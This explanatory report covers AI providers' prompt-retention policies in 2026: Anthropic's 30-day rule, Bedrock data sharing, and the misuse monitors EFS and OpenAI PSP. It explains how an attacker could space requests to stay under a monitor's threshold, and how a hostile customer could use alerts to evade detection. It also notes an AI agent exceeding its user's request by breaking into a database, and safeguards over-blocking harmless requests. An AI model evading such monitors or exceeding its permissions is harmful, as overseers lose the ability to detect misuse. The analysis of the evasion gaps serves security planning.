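The most visible danger is theft, and the harm depends on what people put in their prompts. Notion told affected customers to treat their chats as exposed and to replace any password or key they had pasted in. A company can replace a key within minutes, but it cannot make a client's medical history or a plan to buy a competitor secret again.

A legal demand raises different problems because the provider hands over the text deliberately. If a court orders a provider to produce records, the provider may not know which of them contain a law firm's confidential advice, and the firm may not learn of the demand in time to object. A demand sent to the firm itself would reach people who know which documents are privileged, meaning legally protected from disclosure. In the Times case, customers had to rely on OpenAI to argue on their behalf.

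Insiders can misuse stored text without breaking in. The marketplace sellers in Dragos's study were insiders in this sense, because they received customers' prompts in the normal course of business and chose to read them. The Feishu link seems to have circulated among colleagues. Removing names from stored text helps, but the subject of a transcript may be enough to identify a company.

A leak at the provider can also put regulated customers in breach of their own duties. Lawyers have to take reasonable steps to keep client information confidential, and their clients will blame them for a leak rather than the AI company. Under US health privacy rules, a hospital generally has to notify patients within 60 days of discovering a breach, even if it happened at a supplier.

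Financial information in prompts can cause a problem even without a leak. EU market abuse rules require companies to list the people who have access to inside information, such as an unannounced takeover. If a reviewer at the provider opened a bank's prompt that mentioned the takeover, the reviewer would arguably belong on that list, but the bank might not know about the reviewer. This is a better argument against routine human review than against storage.

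Some public bodies keep such material out of outside AI services altogether. Hong Kong's guide for government departments, issued in July 2026, tells staff not to enter classified or personal data into public or external AI platforms. Taiwan's 2023 guidelines are similar but allow some use of models on the government's own premises. Some companies have also restricted which models staff may use, and for which tasks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, which relays a report by The Information. Many of these firms fear that providers will train on their data, which is a separate issue from storage.

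### Whether careful storage answers the objection

Supporters of retention can reply that a provider could protect its store better than the ones that leaked by deleting text after 30 days, encrypting it and logging every access. Anthropic applied controls of this kind to the data it stores for its most capable models. The two events are a fair test of how much such measures achieve.

| Danger | Deletion after 30 days | Encryption | A record of every access |
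| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A thief copies requests as they arrive | No help | No help, since the server has to read the text | Little help |
| A thief gets into the store | Limits the loss to 30 days of text | Helps only if the thief lacks the key | Shows what the thief took, if the thief cannot alter the record |
| A member of staff reads text without good reason | Limits how much there is to read | Little help against staff with access | Deters, and identifies the person |
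| A court orders the provider to keep or produce text | Fails once the order arrives | No help if the provider holds the key | Little help |

Storing prompts increases how many requests an attacker can copy in a break-in. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a bank sends 10,000 requests a day and an attacker controls the provider's server for one day. With zero retention, the attacker copies 10,000 requests. If the attacker can also open a store of the last 30 days of requests, the total rises to 310,000. If the provider stores only the 2% of requests that its classifiers flag, the total is about 16,000, which avoids most of the extra loss.

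The relative advantage of zero retention shrinks the longer an attacker stays, so providers that detect intruders quickly gain more from it. Phala's attacker could have read requests for about 18 days, from 21 October to 8 November. If the attacker had also obtained a full 30-day store, the loss would have risen from 18 days of text to 48, less than three times as much, compared with 31 times for the one-day attacker.

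Encryption and access records seem most useful against curious or dishonest staff. They would also have helped at a company like Together AI, where one leaked token gave access to a whole collection of samples, but only if reading the text had required a separate key. Neither these measures nor zero retention would have stopped the attacker who took over Phala's server. So the Dragos study supports better security at least as strongly as it supports storing less data.

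The preservation order is a more serious problem for the reply, because it overrode the time limit at OpenAI, a company with far more resources than most of the hosts in Dragos's study. A provider can honestly promise to delete text after 30 days and still have to keep it for months. But the order came from one lawsuit and lasted for part of one year, and the 20 million conversations OpenAI handed over did not include business customers' prompts. A customer mainly worried about hackers could reasonably accept a well-protected 30-day store, but a law firm whose opponents might seek its files has a much stronger reason to refuse one.

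If the firm held the encryption key itself, a court could still order the provider to preserve the stored text, but the provider could not read it or produce a readable copy without the firm. A demand for readable text would therefore have to go to the firm's lawyers. The provider would also need the firm's permission to run classifiers on the text, and if the firm agreed, it would have to decide what they may look for and report.

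## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of vetted organisations. Its first response to attacks spread over many requests was to keep every prompt and answer on both models for 30 days, on every platform, even for customers whose contracts promised zero retention. Twelve weeks later it restored zero retention for some of those customers.

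### What changed, and for whom

The rule did not apply to older models. A bank with a zero-retention agreement could keep using Claude Opus 4.8 under its existing terms, and its text was stored only if someone there turned on storage to use Fable 5. Storage was therefore a condition of using the new models, although Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), a research firm's advice to business clients, described the rule as overriding zero-retention agreements with no opt-out. However, a developer could turn on storage, and the people who had negotiated the zero-retention contract might not hear of it until later.

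Customers who had no zero-retention arrangement had nothing to change. For the rest, Anthropic gives different instructions for each platform.

| How the customer reaches Claude | Where the customer switches storage on | Who holds the stored text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's own API | One workspace (a division of the account) at a time | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | One workspace at a time | Anthropic |
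| Amazon Bedrock | The account or a single project | Amazon |
| Google Cloud | The customer's cloud settings | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | A separate Azure subscription | Anthropic, which processes the requests |

According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic's list of models under the rule, zero retention is not available in any workspace or Azure subscription where those models can be used. A team that turned on Fable 5 in its main workspace therefore seems to have also given up zero retention for its Opus requests there. Bedrock handles retention model by model, so the same team could use both models in one project without affecting its Opus requests.

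The rule probably added the most evidence on Bedrock. On Anthropic's own platform, it affected customers that Anthropic had already approved for zero retention, and they are unlikely to be attackers themselves. Bedrock keeps no text from any customer's use of Opus 4.8, so there is nothing to search even if the account is new and unvetted. Under the rule, text from the most capable models is kept for 30 days, including on Bedrock.

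### Why Anthropic wanted the text

Anthropic introduced the rule mainly to detect attacks that are visible only across many requests. It also wanted to find new kinds of jailbreaks and reduce the number of harmless requests its safeguards blocked.

Fable 5 could refuse a request about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass it to Opus 4.8. According to Forrester, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that it had tuned the system cautiously, so it caught some harmless requests. Stored examples would show which refusals were mistakes. This is a weaker reason for overriding zero retention, since Anthropic could look for mistakes in the traffic of customers who already accepted storage. But hospitals and security firms are among the customers most likely to ask harmless questions that look dangerous, and many of them prefer zero retention. In September, Anthropic's *Made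 with Fable 5.1* reported that its newest cybersecurity safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless requests than before. Anthropic did not say how much the stored traffic had contributed to this improvement.

By then Anthropic was also citing credentials stolen from business customers. This is the best argument for including vetted customers in the rule, since vetting a customer does not prevent someone else from stealing its credentials.

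Anthropic has not published a case in which the 30-day store revealed an attack, and it reported in September that it had found almost no misuse of the Fable and Mythos models. That could mean the safeguards worked, that attackers preferred models with fewer restrictions, or that the store had not existed long enough to reveal an attack. On 12 June Anthropic withdrew both models for all users to comply with a US government export control directive, and restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Customers could use Fable 5 on about 65 of the 84 days between the launch and the change of 1 September.

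### Who could read the stored text

Anthropic lets only its approved reviewers open stored conversations, and it logs each access. Eligible organisations can also manage their own encryption keys and add "access transparency" logs, which, as the name suggests, should let a customer see when someone has opened its data. These logs matter because with only an internal log, however secure, the customer has to trust that Anthropic reads it.

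Anthropic usually stores text for 30 days but can keep some of it longer. At launch, it promised deletion within that time in "almost all cases". It later named two exceptions, for text that its automated safety systems have flagged and text that the law requires it to keep. On its page about Covered Models, the company's term for the models under the rule, Anthropic instead says it keeps text for "at least 30 days" and makes an exception for text under a safety investigation. The difference matters to customers because a classifier can flag a harmless question by mistake, whereas an investigation suggests that a person has decided the text is important. Anthropic's general policy allows it to keep flagged exchanges for up to two years.

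The exception for legal duties covers orders like the one that stopped OpenAI from deleting conversations in 2025. A law firm that accepted storage to use Fable 5 would lose zero retention's protection against such orders, at least for its Fable traffic.

Anthropic gave a fuller account in a technical white paper on its Trust Center, where it publishes security documents for customers. In July its help page referred readers to the paper for the privacy controls and the threat model, meaning the dangers the controls should protect the stored text from. According to Forrester, the paper also explains how Anthropic uses the data and when it keeps text for longer than 30 days. By October the rule was still in force, but the help page no longer mentioned the paper and referred readers only to the Trust Center in general.

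Some customers also worried about government access. Forrester noted that the 30-day window matched a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government before their release, and concluded that safety monitoring now sat close to "potential government visibility". This inference is weak because the order concerns access to models, not to customers' prompts.

The security researcher Chris Farris raised a stronger concern in a critique published by Securosis, a security research firm. Anthropic is an American company, and the CLOUD Act, a US law, lets American authorities demand data from American companies even if they store it abroad. Amazon is also American, so European customers of Bedrock were already dealing with a company under the Act. The main change for them was that authorities would now have stored text to demand.

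### How the rule reached Amazon Bedrock

The rule affected Bedrock's customers the most, because with every earlier model on the service, prompts and answers had stayed inside Amazon's systems and the companies that developed the models never saw them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) points out that this guarantee had helped Bedrock pass companies' legal and security reviews.

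AWS customers could use Fable 5 only if they opted in to data sharing. They had to change a setting called "provider_data_share" through Amazon's API, since the AWS console had no page for it. AWS warned in its launch announcement that once customers opted in, their data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary". In its documentation that month, AWS said that Amazon shared prompts and answers with Anthropic, which could keep them for up to 30 days.

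Anthropic, however, told Bedrock customers that the stored data stayed in AWS. Farris suggested that the two statements could both be true if the text sat on Amazon's storage and Anthropic's classifiers and approved reviewers read it there. But Farris added that neither company had put this in writing, so a customer could not tell its own clients or regulators where the data was or who could read it.

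When AWS announced Fable 5.1 at the start of September, it required the "aws_review" setting instead, which does not share the text with Anthropic. AWS now says that Bedrock does not share content with model providers "today", which leaves open whether Amazon sent any customers' text to Anthropic in June or July.

The new arrangement addresses most of the privacy objection but weakens Anthropic's security case. If an attacker splits a task between Bedrock and Anthropic's own API, and Anthropic never receives the Bedrock part, neither Anthropic nor Amazon's reviewers can see the whole task. Classifiers supplied by Anthropic could run inside Amazon's systems, but their findings would still have to be linked to what Anthropic sees on its own platform.

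The June arrangement also left a gap in the records of some of the most suspicious requests. When Fable 5's safeguards declined a request and Opus 4.8 answered it instead, Amazon treated the answer under the rules for Opus and neither stored nor shared it. The retained records would normally have included the request but not the answer, so an investigator could have seen what someone tried to do but not how much the weaker model helped.

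Farris criticised Amazon's launch more harshly than the rule. The new setting went live at the same time as the models, with no warning to security teams, and anyone with a suitable key could change it for a whole account with one command. Amazon recorded the change under a different label from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a company's security software could miss it. Farris also found that Amazon's documentation at launch omitted its policy for blocking every mode except zero retention. Amazon later advised customers to put Fable 5 in its own project and keep their other work under zero retention.

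The withdrawal of 12 June temporarily made this worse, because customers who had opted in during the first three days still had an account-wide permission to share data but no model that needed it. InfoQ advised them to apply Farris's version of the blocking policy.

### How customers reacted

On 10 June, the day after the launch, Reuters relayed a report by The Verge that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the rule. Microsoft was concerned about customer data and confidential information. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* adds that staff could still use other outside companies' models, which suggests that Microsoft objected to the data retention, not to outside models. Microsoft was selling the same model to its cloud customers through Foundry.

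The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit with no patients or clients to protect, also objected. It tests AI models on secret puzzles, and it declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed the questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. If the questions leaked, AI developers could train their models on them, and later scores would mean little. A promise not to train on the text would not have removed the risk of a leak.

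Businesses with regulated data faced more paperwork. According to Farris, European companies would have to revisit several things if Anthropic could read their text, including their data processing contracts, the list of suppliers that handle personal data, their records of how they use that data, and the legal basis for each use. InfoQ quoted a German Bedrock user who called the rule a "deal breaker" and an employee of a health company who asked how to get a contract with Anthropic under HIPAA. The health company's existing contract was with Amazon.

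Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, goes further, reporting that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing the data would violate the EU's data protection law and other privacy rules. This overstates the legal obstacle. EU law does not generally ban a supplier from storing personal data for a limited time if the contract, purpose and security meet its requirements, and Anthropic offers US health customers an arrangement that permits storage. Many firms could have complied by doing the work on Farris's list, but they chose not to or had promised their clients stricter terms.

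A company that refused Fable 5 could also have its text stored if one of its suppliers used the model. Forrester warned that any supplier could switch on a model of this class overnight. If a law firm's document software began to use Fable 5, the firm's files could be stored for 30 days under a contract the firm had never seen. Forrester advised clients to put suppliers that use Fable 5 through a stricter risk review and to write AI and data terms into their contracts.

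The evidence that customers accepted the security case comes mainly from Anthropic. The company reported that the businesses it consulted generally understood the value of storage, and that many already monitored their own staff for misuse and wanted help monitoring AI agents too. This seems plausible for large banks, which have long experience with fraud. A commenter quoted by InfoQ partly defended Anthropic, arguing that keeping text briefly to detect misuse carries different risks from training the next model on it. The commenter still considered retention a legitimate concern for healthcare and finance.

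Nobody has published a count of the customers who refused. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* refers only to "many businesses". When Fable 5 returned on 1 July after its withdrawal, an update to *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026) said that its warning to readers in those fields still applied because Anthropic had kept the rule.

### The change of 1 September

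According to Axios, Anthropic wrote in a risk report published in August that it expected the rule to be unpopular and to pose real risks to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". The company still called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests.

OpenAI instead confirmed that month that approved business customers could use its most capable models with zero retention, and it previewed a system for spotting patterns without reading the prompts. A day later, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic planned to let companies hold the 30 days of data themselves. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*, which relays Bloomberg's story, reports that Anthropic had been developing this option for months with customers in regulated industries.

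On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the replacement system. Because it was not ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime, and later extended the offer to Fable 5.2. The default for everyone else is still 30-day storage, although some headlines described the change as dropping the rule.

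The temporary offer covers a customer's own internal business applications, such as a bank's assistant that only its staff can reach. A company that sells a product built on Claude can pass the option on to its own eligible business customers only under terms agreed with Anthropic. This restriction makes sense for security, since Anthropic knows much less about the users of someone else's product. Classifiers still check each request as it arrives, and Anthropic can change or withdraw the offer, including in response to misuse. On AWS, the offer runs until 31 December 2026.

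Anthropic's announcement and its temporary offer were hard to reconcile. Anthropic called it "not sufficient" to check each interaction and discard the data, but on the same day it allowed eligible customers to use its most capable public model on roughly those terms for up to four months. The model had also become more capable. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, had the strongest hacking skills of any model it had released.

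Anthropic could reply that it was accepting a small risk for a short time. Eligible customers have an account history, their outside users are excluded, and Anthropic can end the arrangement if it sees abuse. That is a reasonable reply about deliberate misuse by customers, but it doesn't address Anthropic's own point about stolen keys, because a thief using an eligible bank's key would also get zero retention.

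### Competition and monitoring

In 2025, researchers studying how to give cyber defenders early access to powerful models warned that AI developers have a commercial reason to undercut one another on security. A developer can attract customers by requiring less monitoring or storing less data, because customers may prefer the company that seems to protect their privacy better. The researchers added that the level of monitoring individual organisations will accept might not be the level that is best for society.

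The incentive works because the losses fall on different parties. A provider that insists on storage loses sales, but if it stores nothing and misses an attack, much of the harm falls on the company that the attacker breaks into, which may not be a customer. Two providers might both prefer that everyone store text for 30 days, yet each would gain customers by being the one that didn't. In its remark about competitors, Anthropic describes this problem as a provider that faces it.

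The order of events fits the warning. Anthropic adopted a stricter rule alone, its main rival advertised zero retention, and within about two weeks Anthropic was offering zero retention too. At the Fable 5.1 launch, Anthropic presented the change alongside a price cut and described it as a response to customer feedback, as a company would when changing a product feature that was losing it sales.

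But the timing does not prove that OpenAI caused the change. If Bloomberg's account is right, Anthropic had been working on the replacement for months. Customers could also keep zero retention without moving to a rival by staying with Opus 4.8, and the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its tests. Anthropic would therefore have faced pressure even without OpenAI's offer, though the offer may well have affected how quickly and generously Anthropic responded.

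Monitoring also did not end entirely, although the 2025 warning in its simplest form would suggest that outcome. Both companies promised systems that would examine activity across requests while keeping the text from their own staff. The researchers had similarly suggested that providers could monitor usage volumes and login records, which reveal little confidential material, and use encryption or protected hardware to analyse the rest. Competition may have pushed the companies to develop these methods sooner, but it also led Anthropic to relax its rule before its own replacement was ready.

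The customers who gained most had the most bargaining power. Anthropic's discussions covered a quarter of the Fortune 100 (the largest US companies by revenue) and every US bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. A small firm with no account manager can ask for the exception but has less to offer in return. Large customers are probably safer users, but their keys are worth more to a thief, and their heavy traffic makes a thief's requests easier to hide. The exception therefore removes text from some of the accounts where a stolen key would be hardest to notice by other means.

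A minimum standard for all providers would remove the advantage of storing less, but the EU's Code of Practice sets no storage period.

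## Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is Anthropic's attempt to keep the logs required by its June 2026 30-day retention rule without holding them itself. The customer stores its prompts and the model's answers in its own cloud account, where automated systems read them, and any warnings go to the customer's security team. Anthropic announced the system on 1 September 2026 and opened a public beta in late November, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*.

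Companies have to apply for the beta, and Anthropic warns on the application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, that completing the form does not guarantee access.

### Three controls that customers turn on separately

EFS combines three controls: storage in the customer's own cloud account, encryption with the customer's own keys, and review by automated systems alone. Anthropic lets customers turn on whichever ones they need, so two banks could both use EFS and have quite different protection. One might turn on all three controls, while the other might only switch off human review and leave its text on Anthropic's servers.

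Anthropic's developer documentation calls the version that counts as zero retention "EFS ZDR". Under EFS ZDR, "not stored" means that Anthropic does not store the text. The text still exists in the customer's storage, and Anthropic calls it "Sealed Safety Data".

Banks cared a great deal about who could read the text. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, helped to design the system. *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes the center's chief executive, Scott DePasquale, as saying that they had defined, among other things, "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", which suggests that such conditions exist. Anthropic's promise in its announcement of "no Anthropic human review required" is also weaker than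 a ban. Pogorelec's November article on the beta makes a stronger claim, that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review the content. These statements are consistent if the ban covers only customers who turn on fully automated review.

### From a prompt to a Safety Case

Suppose a bank uses Claude Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's own API with all three controls on. Safety classifiers individually check each request the bank's software sends, and EFS adds a second layer of monitoring.

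Anthropic then transfers the prompt and the answer to the bank's storage, for example in Amazon's file storage service, S3. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. The bank decides who may open the files and can log each access.

The bank also holds the encryption key, which it creates in its cloud provider's key service. According to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, a customer can replace the key, audit how Anthropic uses it, and remove Anthropic's access. The key protects only data written after the customer turns it on, so anything Anthropic stored earlier stays under Anthropic's own keys.

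The monitor reads a rolling window of the bank's traffic, in which new requests replace the oldest. It looks for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs that the bank's credentials have been stolen or leaked. It can also detect when an AI agent goes beyond its user's request, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.

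Anthropic's announcement does not give the length of the window. Pogorelec pointed out that this makes it hard to judge what an attacker could hide by spacing out the activity. As a hypothetical example, suppose the monitor raises an alert after ten suspicious requests in one window, and an attacker needs to send 40. By sending no more than nine per window, the attacker could finish in about four weeks if the window is seven days, or about four months if it is 30 days. A thief would find the longer wait much riskier, because the bank might replace the stolen key in the meantime, but a state intelligence service might be willing to wait.

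The customer's own deletion rules may also shorten the monitoring window. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that customers store the data under their own retention policies. If a bank deletes its logs after seven days, monitoring cannot cover the previous 30 days. Unless Anthropic sets a minimum retention period, some customers will get weaker monitoring than others.

When the monitor finds a pattern that looks like a threat, it creates a Safety Case, an alert that contains no prompts or answers. The bank's security team can collect the case from its own storage or through an API, and can load it into the software where it already gathers security alerts. To find out what happened, an analyst has to open the text in the bank's logs. Because the case leaves that text out, the bank can send it to everyone on its security desk without showing them a client's takeover plans.

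The main gain over Legacy ZDR is that the text is still available to investigate an incident. If the bank's agent did break into an internal database, the analyst could look in the logs for what led it to do so. Pogorelec describes the stored material as inputs and outputs, which would normally include the documents and tool results that the bank's software sent to the model but may not include the model's full written reasoning.

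It is unknown how well the monitor works. Anthropic's announcement contains no figures for the share of attacks the monitor catches or the share of cases that are false alarms.

### Features that stop working

Anthropic said in September that none of the three controls would change the model's behaviour, API prices or rate limits (caps on how much a customer can send in a given time). They do reduce the features available to customers. According to Anthropic's documentation from early December, the batch service rejects new jobs and Anthropic's hosted agent service does not run if a customer uses EFS ZDR or only turns off Anthropic's human review. A customer that uses its own encryption key also loses structured outputs (answers in a fixed template) on Covered Models.

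Refusing these requests closes a gap in Legacy ZDR, which lets developers use features that store text. But EFS still doesn't cover uploaded files or Anthropic's code execution tool, and Anthropic tells customers not to rely on the API to block them. A firm that wants to keep all its text in its own storage has to prevent its developers from using those features.

### How EFS fits with the 30-day rule

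At the start of the beta, Anthropic's documents seemed to contradict each other. On 25 November the developer documentation listed only two special arrangements, zero retention and one for US health data. It did not mention EFS, and it required 30-day retention for Covered Models unless Anthropic expressly authorised otherwise. By 4 December Anthropic had added EFS as a third arrangement.

Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* gives EFS as an example of express authorisation. Anthropic or the cloud platform therefore still stores data from Covered Models for 30 days by default, and EFS is an exception for particular customers.

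Retention settings apply to individual workspaces, so one company can have several arrangements at once. Its research team might use Fable 5.2 under EFS, its marketing team might use the same model under 30-day storage, and its lawyers might stay on Opus under Legacy ZDR. Someone investigating a stolen key would first have to identify the key's workspace, since that determines whether the customer, Anthropic or no one has the text.

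### What reaches Anthropic and when it can act

Anthropic says that flags go "directly to the customer", but this does not rule out Anthropic keeping a record too. On the Claude API, Anthropic's own systems run the monitor and produce the case, so Anthropic holds the finding at least briefly. Anthropic also keeps classifier results for zero-retention customers to enforce its usage policy. If it does the same under EFS, it would have a score or label for suspicious requests even though none of its staff can read the requests. Neither statement settles whether Anthropic also keeps the monitor's more useful finding, that a group of harmless-looking requests amounts to an attack.

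Anthropic's classifiers can block individual requests as they arrive. Anthropic can presumably also restrict an account based on the classifier results, since it says it keeps those results for enforcement.

Anthropic's two-year clause on flagged content could let it keep the content itself, not only a signal. The clause applies "even with ZDR or HIPAA arrangements in place", and Anthropic's documentation elsewhere treats EFS as a form of ZDR, so on a plain reading the clause covers EFS customers too. That would be hard to reconcile with the report that Anthropic keeps no copy after the transfer. A bank that chose EFS to keep its text in its own account should settle this in its contract.

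EFS also depends on the customer's cooperation, which the customer can withdraw in several ways. The last column of this table is inferred from Anthropic's other rules.

| What the customer does | Effect on the evidence | Anthropic's likely response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletes logs early | The monitor and any later investigator lose that text | Little, unless the contract sets a minimum period |
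| Removes Anthropic's access to the key | The text survives, but the monitor cannot read it | Refuse the customer's requests to Covered Models |
| Deletes the key | The text becomes unrecoverable | Refuse the customer's requests to Covered Models |
| Ignores a Safety Case | The logs survive until the customer deletes them | Act on its own classifier results, if it has them |

Anthropic seems likely to refuse requests from a workspace that has blocked its monitoring. The Stack reported that customers under EFS must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Anthropic already rejects requests to Covered Models from workspaces without an acceptable storage arrangement, and it would make little sense to treat a workspace that had blocked monitoring more leniently.

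It is much less certain what happens if a customer ignores a case. Anthropic's announcement says only that the customer's people "take it from there". It sets no deadline for a reply, and customers do not have to tell Anthropic what they found. A deadline or reporting requirement would matter most in a case like the break-ins during Anthropic's tests, where the affected organisation did not know that anything had happened.

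### The versions that Amazon and Google run

The route by which a customer reaches Claude determines who runs the monitor.

| Route to Claude | Who runs the monitor | Do Anthropic's systems read the logs? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude API | Anthropic | Yes, automated systems only |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Yes, automated systems only |
| Claude on Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes, automated systems only |
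| Claude on Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | No |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | No |
| Microsoft Foundry | Not yet available | Not yet available |

Pogorelec reports that in the versions Amazon and Google manage, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the whole data flow stays within its environment. The customer still receives the Safety Cases, but Anthropic does not receive the text, and the published descriptions don't suggest that it receives the cases. If attackers misused Claude through a Bedrock customer, Anthropic would probably learn of it only from Amazon, the customer or a victim. Anthropic would still have the duty to report serious incidents under the EU's AI Act.

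For Bedrock customers, EFS would replace storage on Amazon's own systems. In early November AWS said the programme "plans to enable" customer-managed keys and customer-owned storage. Once the temporary zero retention for eligible customers ends on 31 December 2026, AWS will store their traffic for up to 30 days. A Bedrock customer that has not set up its own storage by then could go from no logs to a month of them on Amazon's systems.

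EFS would change more on Google Cloud. By default, Google logs every prompt to and response from the Fable and Mythos models for up to 30 days, lets authorised employees assess flagged prompts, and does not encrypt these logs with the customer's key. In late November it still required customers to share their Fable 5 and Mythos 5 data with Anthropic, although according to Anthropic's help page, stored data stayed in Google's cloud. The same confusion arose on Bedrock in June. If Pogorelec's description is right, customers on the Google-managed version of EFS no longer have to share that data with anyone outside Google.

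Separate operators make it harder to connect attacks on different customers, as they already did under the 30-day rule. Suppose a thief has keys from three banks and sends a third of an attack through each. If all three banks use Anthropic's API, Anthropic's monitor is allowed to read all three logs and could in principle find the link. If one bank uses Bedrock and another uses Google, no single monitor can read all three logs. Even on one platform, a Safety Case based on the three banks' logs could reveal to each bank that the others had been attacked. Anthropic's announcement does not explain whether the monitor compares activity across customers.

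### Why large customers wanted it

Under EFS, the text stays in systems that a customer's own security staff, auditors and regulators already know. Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, said in Anthropic's announcement that its logs would stay in an environment and under keys that it manages, while Anthropic ran the detection. A consulting partner said the arrangement would let it use AI in regulated parts of its business where it previously could not.

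The customer's own reviewers are also likely to judge alerts better than Anthropic's would. A bank's analyst can find out within minutes whether an apparent break-in was an authorised test by the bank's security team, while a reviewer at Anthropic would have to write to the bank to ask. This matters most for security firms and laboratories, whose ordinary work frequently sets off classifiers.

Anthropic chose these statements for its own announcement, and several of the companies were describing a product they could not yet use. Stripe, a payments company, and Cognition, which makes AI software engineers, wrote about what EFS "will" do. Their comments are good evidence of what large companies want from a provider, but little evidence of whether the monitor catches attackers.

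### Access without storage

Critics object that a company can read data without storing it. The software vendor MindStudio writes in its guide to the change, *Anthropic's Zero Data Retention*, that companies store their own data but Anthropic still reads it.

The objection is fair for some claims about EFS. Cognition said that customer data and identities "never leave our side", which cannot be literally true because a model has to process a prompt to answer it. Customers also pay their cloud provider for reading the stored data and for "data egress" (moving data out of the cloud), so the text may leave the customer's storage again after the original request when Anthropic runs the monitor.

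Anthropic's systems process every prompt under both Legacy ZDR and EFS, so the difference between them is smaller than it sounds. EFS adds a second reading, done later and alongside other requests. In return, the customer can keep the access log in its own account to check on that reading, and can cut off the monitor at any time. The log will show that the monitor read a file, but not what the monitor concluded or whether it recorded anything.

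A standing permission is also a security risk. An attacker who took over Anthropic's monitoring system might be able to use the permission to read many customers' logs at once, whereas breaking into one customer's storage would expose only that customer. Customers could revoke the permission, but they could not get back what the attacker had already copied.

For some firms, the larger problem is that the logs exist at all. A law firm on Legacy ZDR that keeps no record of its lawyers' prompts has none for an opponent to demand. Under EFS, the firm stores those prompts, and a court could order it to preserve or produce them. The demand would at least go to the firm rather than its provider. But a firm that worries mainly about litigation might do better to stay with an older model under Legacy ZDR.

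### Who does the work and who pays

Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but the customer's cloud provider charges for storing, writing, reading and moving the data. These charges should be small for most customers. Suppose, with invented prices, that a company sends 10,000 requests a day of 400 kilobytes each, because its agents resend long histories. That is 4 gigabytes a day, or 120 gigabytes over 30 days. If storing a gigabyte costs 2 cents a month and moving one out of the cloud costs 9 cents, the company would pay about $13 a month if the monitor read each record once. If the monitor reread the full 30 days of data every day, the bill would be about $330. Only companies with far more traffic would notice the cost, which would also depend on how often the monitor reads the data.

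Staff are much more expensive. Pogorelec observed that the security team at a regulated firm now has to staff the alert queue itself. A case that arrives on a Saturday night is useful only if someone opens it. Large banks have people on duty at all hours, but a health company with 200 employees may have one person who handles security alongside other work. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic's reviewers would have looked at the flagged text for both kinds of company.

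Anthropic replies that customers asked for help with monitoring. This is convincing in the case of the banks and large companies that helped design EFS. Each control is optional, so smaller firms can leave human review on, but Anthropic's staff may then read their text.

### When the customer is the culprit

Alerting the customer works well when the customer is the victim. A bank whose key has been stolen has a strong reason to act on a Safety Case, and it can replace the key faster than Anthropic can find out what happened. Alerts also usually work well when one employee misuses the model, unless that employee is on the team that receives them.

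This arrangement does not work when the organisation itself is behind the attack. A company set up as a front for hackers would learn from the notice that the monitor had spotted its campaign and which of its disguises had failed. It could then change its methods, move to another provider, or destroy the evidence by deleting its encryption key.

Several safeguards reduce this risk. Anthropic decides which organisations are eligible, and a newly formed front company would struggle to qualify. Single-request checks still apply to hostile customers, and Amazon and Google reserve the right to suspend customers who do not deal with abuse. But single-request checks tend to miss attacks made of harmless-looking steps, and the best detector for those attacks reports to the customer, who in this case is the attacker.

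Anthropic could narrow this gap without reading anyone's text. For example, it could receive a notice whenever the monitor opens a case in the most dangerous categories, or only when a customer has left such a case unanswered for several days. The notice would need little more than an account number, a date and a type of harm. Some customers would object even to that, since a bank may not want a supplier to know that it is investigating a possible break-in. But OpenAI proposes something similar in its Private Safety Processing, where the alert goes to the provider.

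## OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

Private Safety Processing (PSP) is OpenAI's system for finding misuse that is visible only across several requests, without letting its staff read the text. Like Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, it can leave the stored text with the customer. However, OpenAI also receives a safety signal, an alert that names a type of suspected activity but contains no prompts or answers. OpenAI can suspend a customer because of this signal.

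OpenAI previewed the system on 19 August 2026. A phased rollout to API customers began on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, the consultancy Convective's guide for companies that buy AI services. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that early testers included Microsoft and the data company Databricks. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for September. Its developer documentation cites an appendix of the paper, but the paper does not seem to be public. The announcement and documentation leave out several details that customers would need.

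### Which requests the system saves

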